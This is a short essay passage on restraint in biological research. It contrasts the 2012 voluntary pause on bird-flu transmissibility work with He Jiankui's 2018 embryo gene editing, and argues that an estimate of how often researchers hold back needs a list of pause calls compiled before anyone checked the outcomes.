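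Other examples would leave a different impression. In January 2012, researchers who had made bird flu spread more easily between ferrets agreed to pause their work for 60 days, and the pause lasted a year. In 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos, although most of his colleagues thought nobody should do this yet. With his case in place of Adamala's, restraint in biology would look much more fragile. A fair estimate of how often researchers hold back would have to start from a list of every public call for a pause in some field over several decades, compiled before anyone checked the outcomes.
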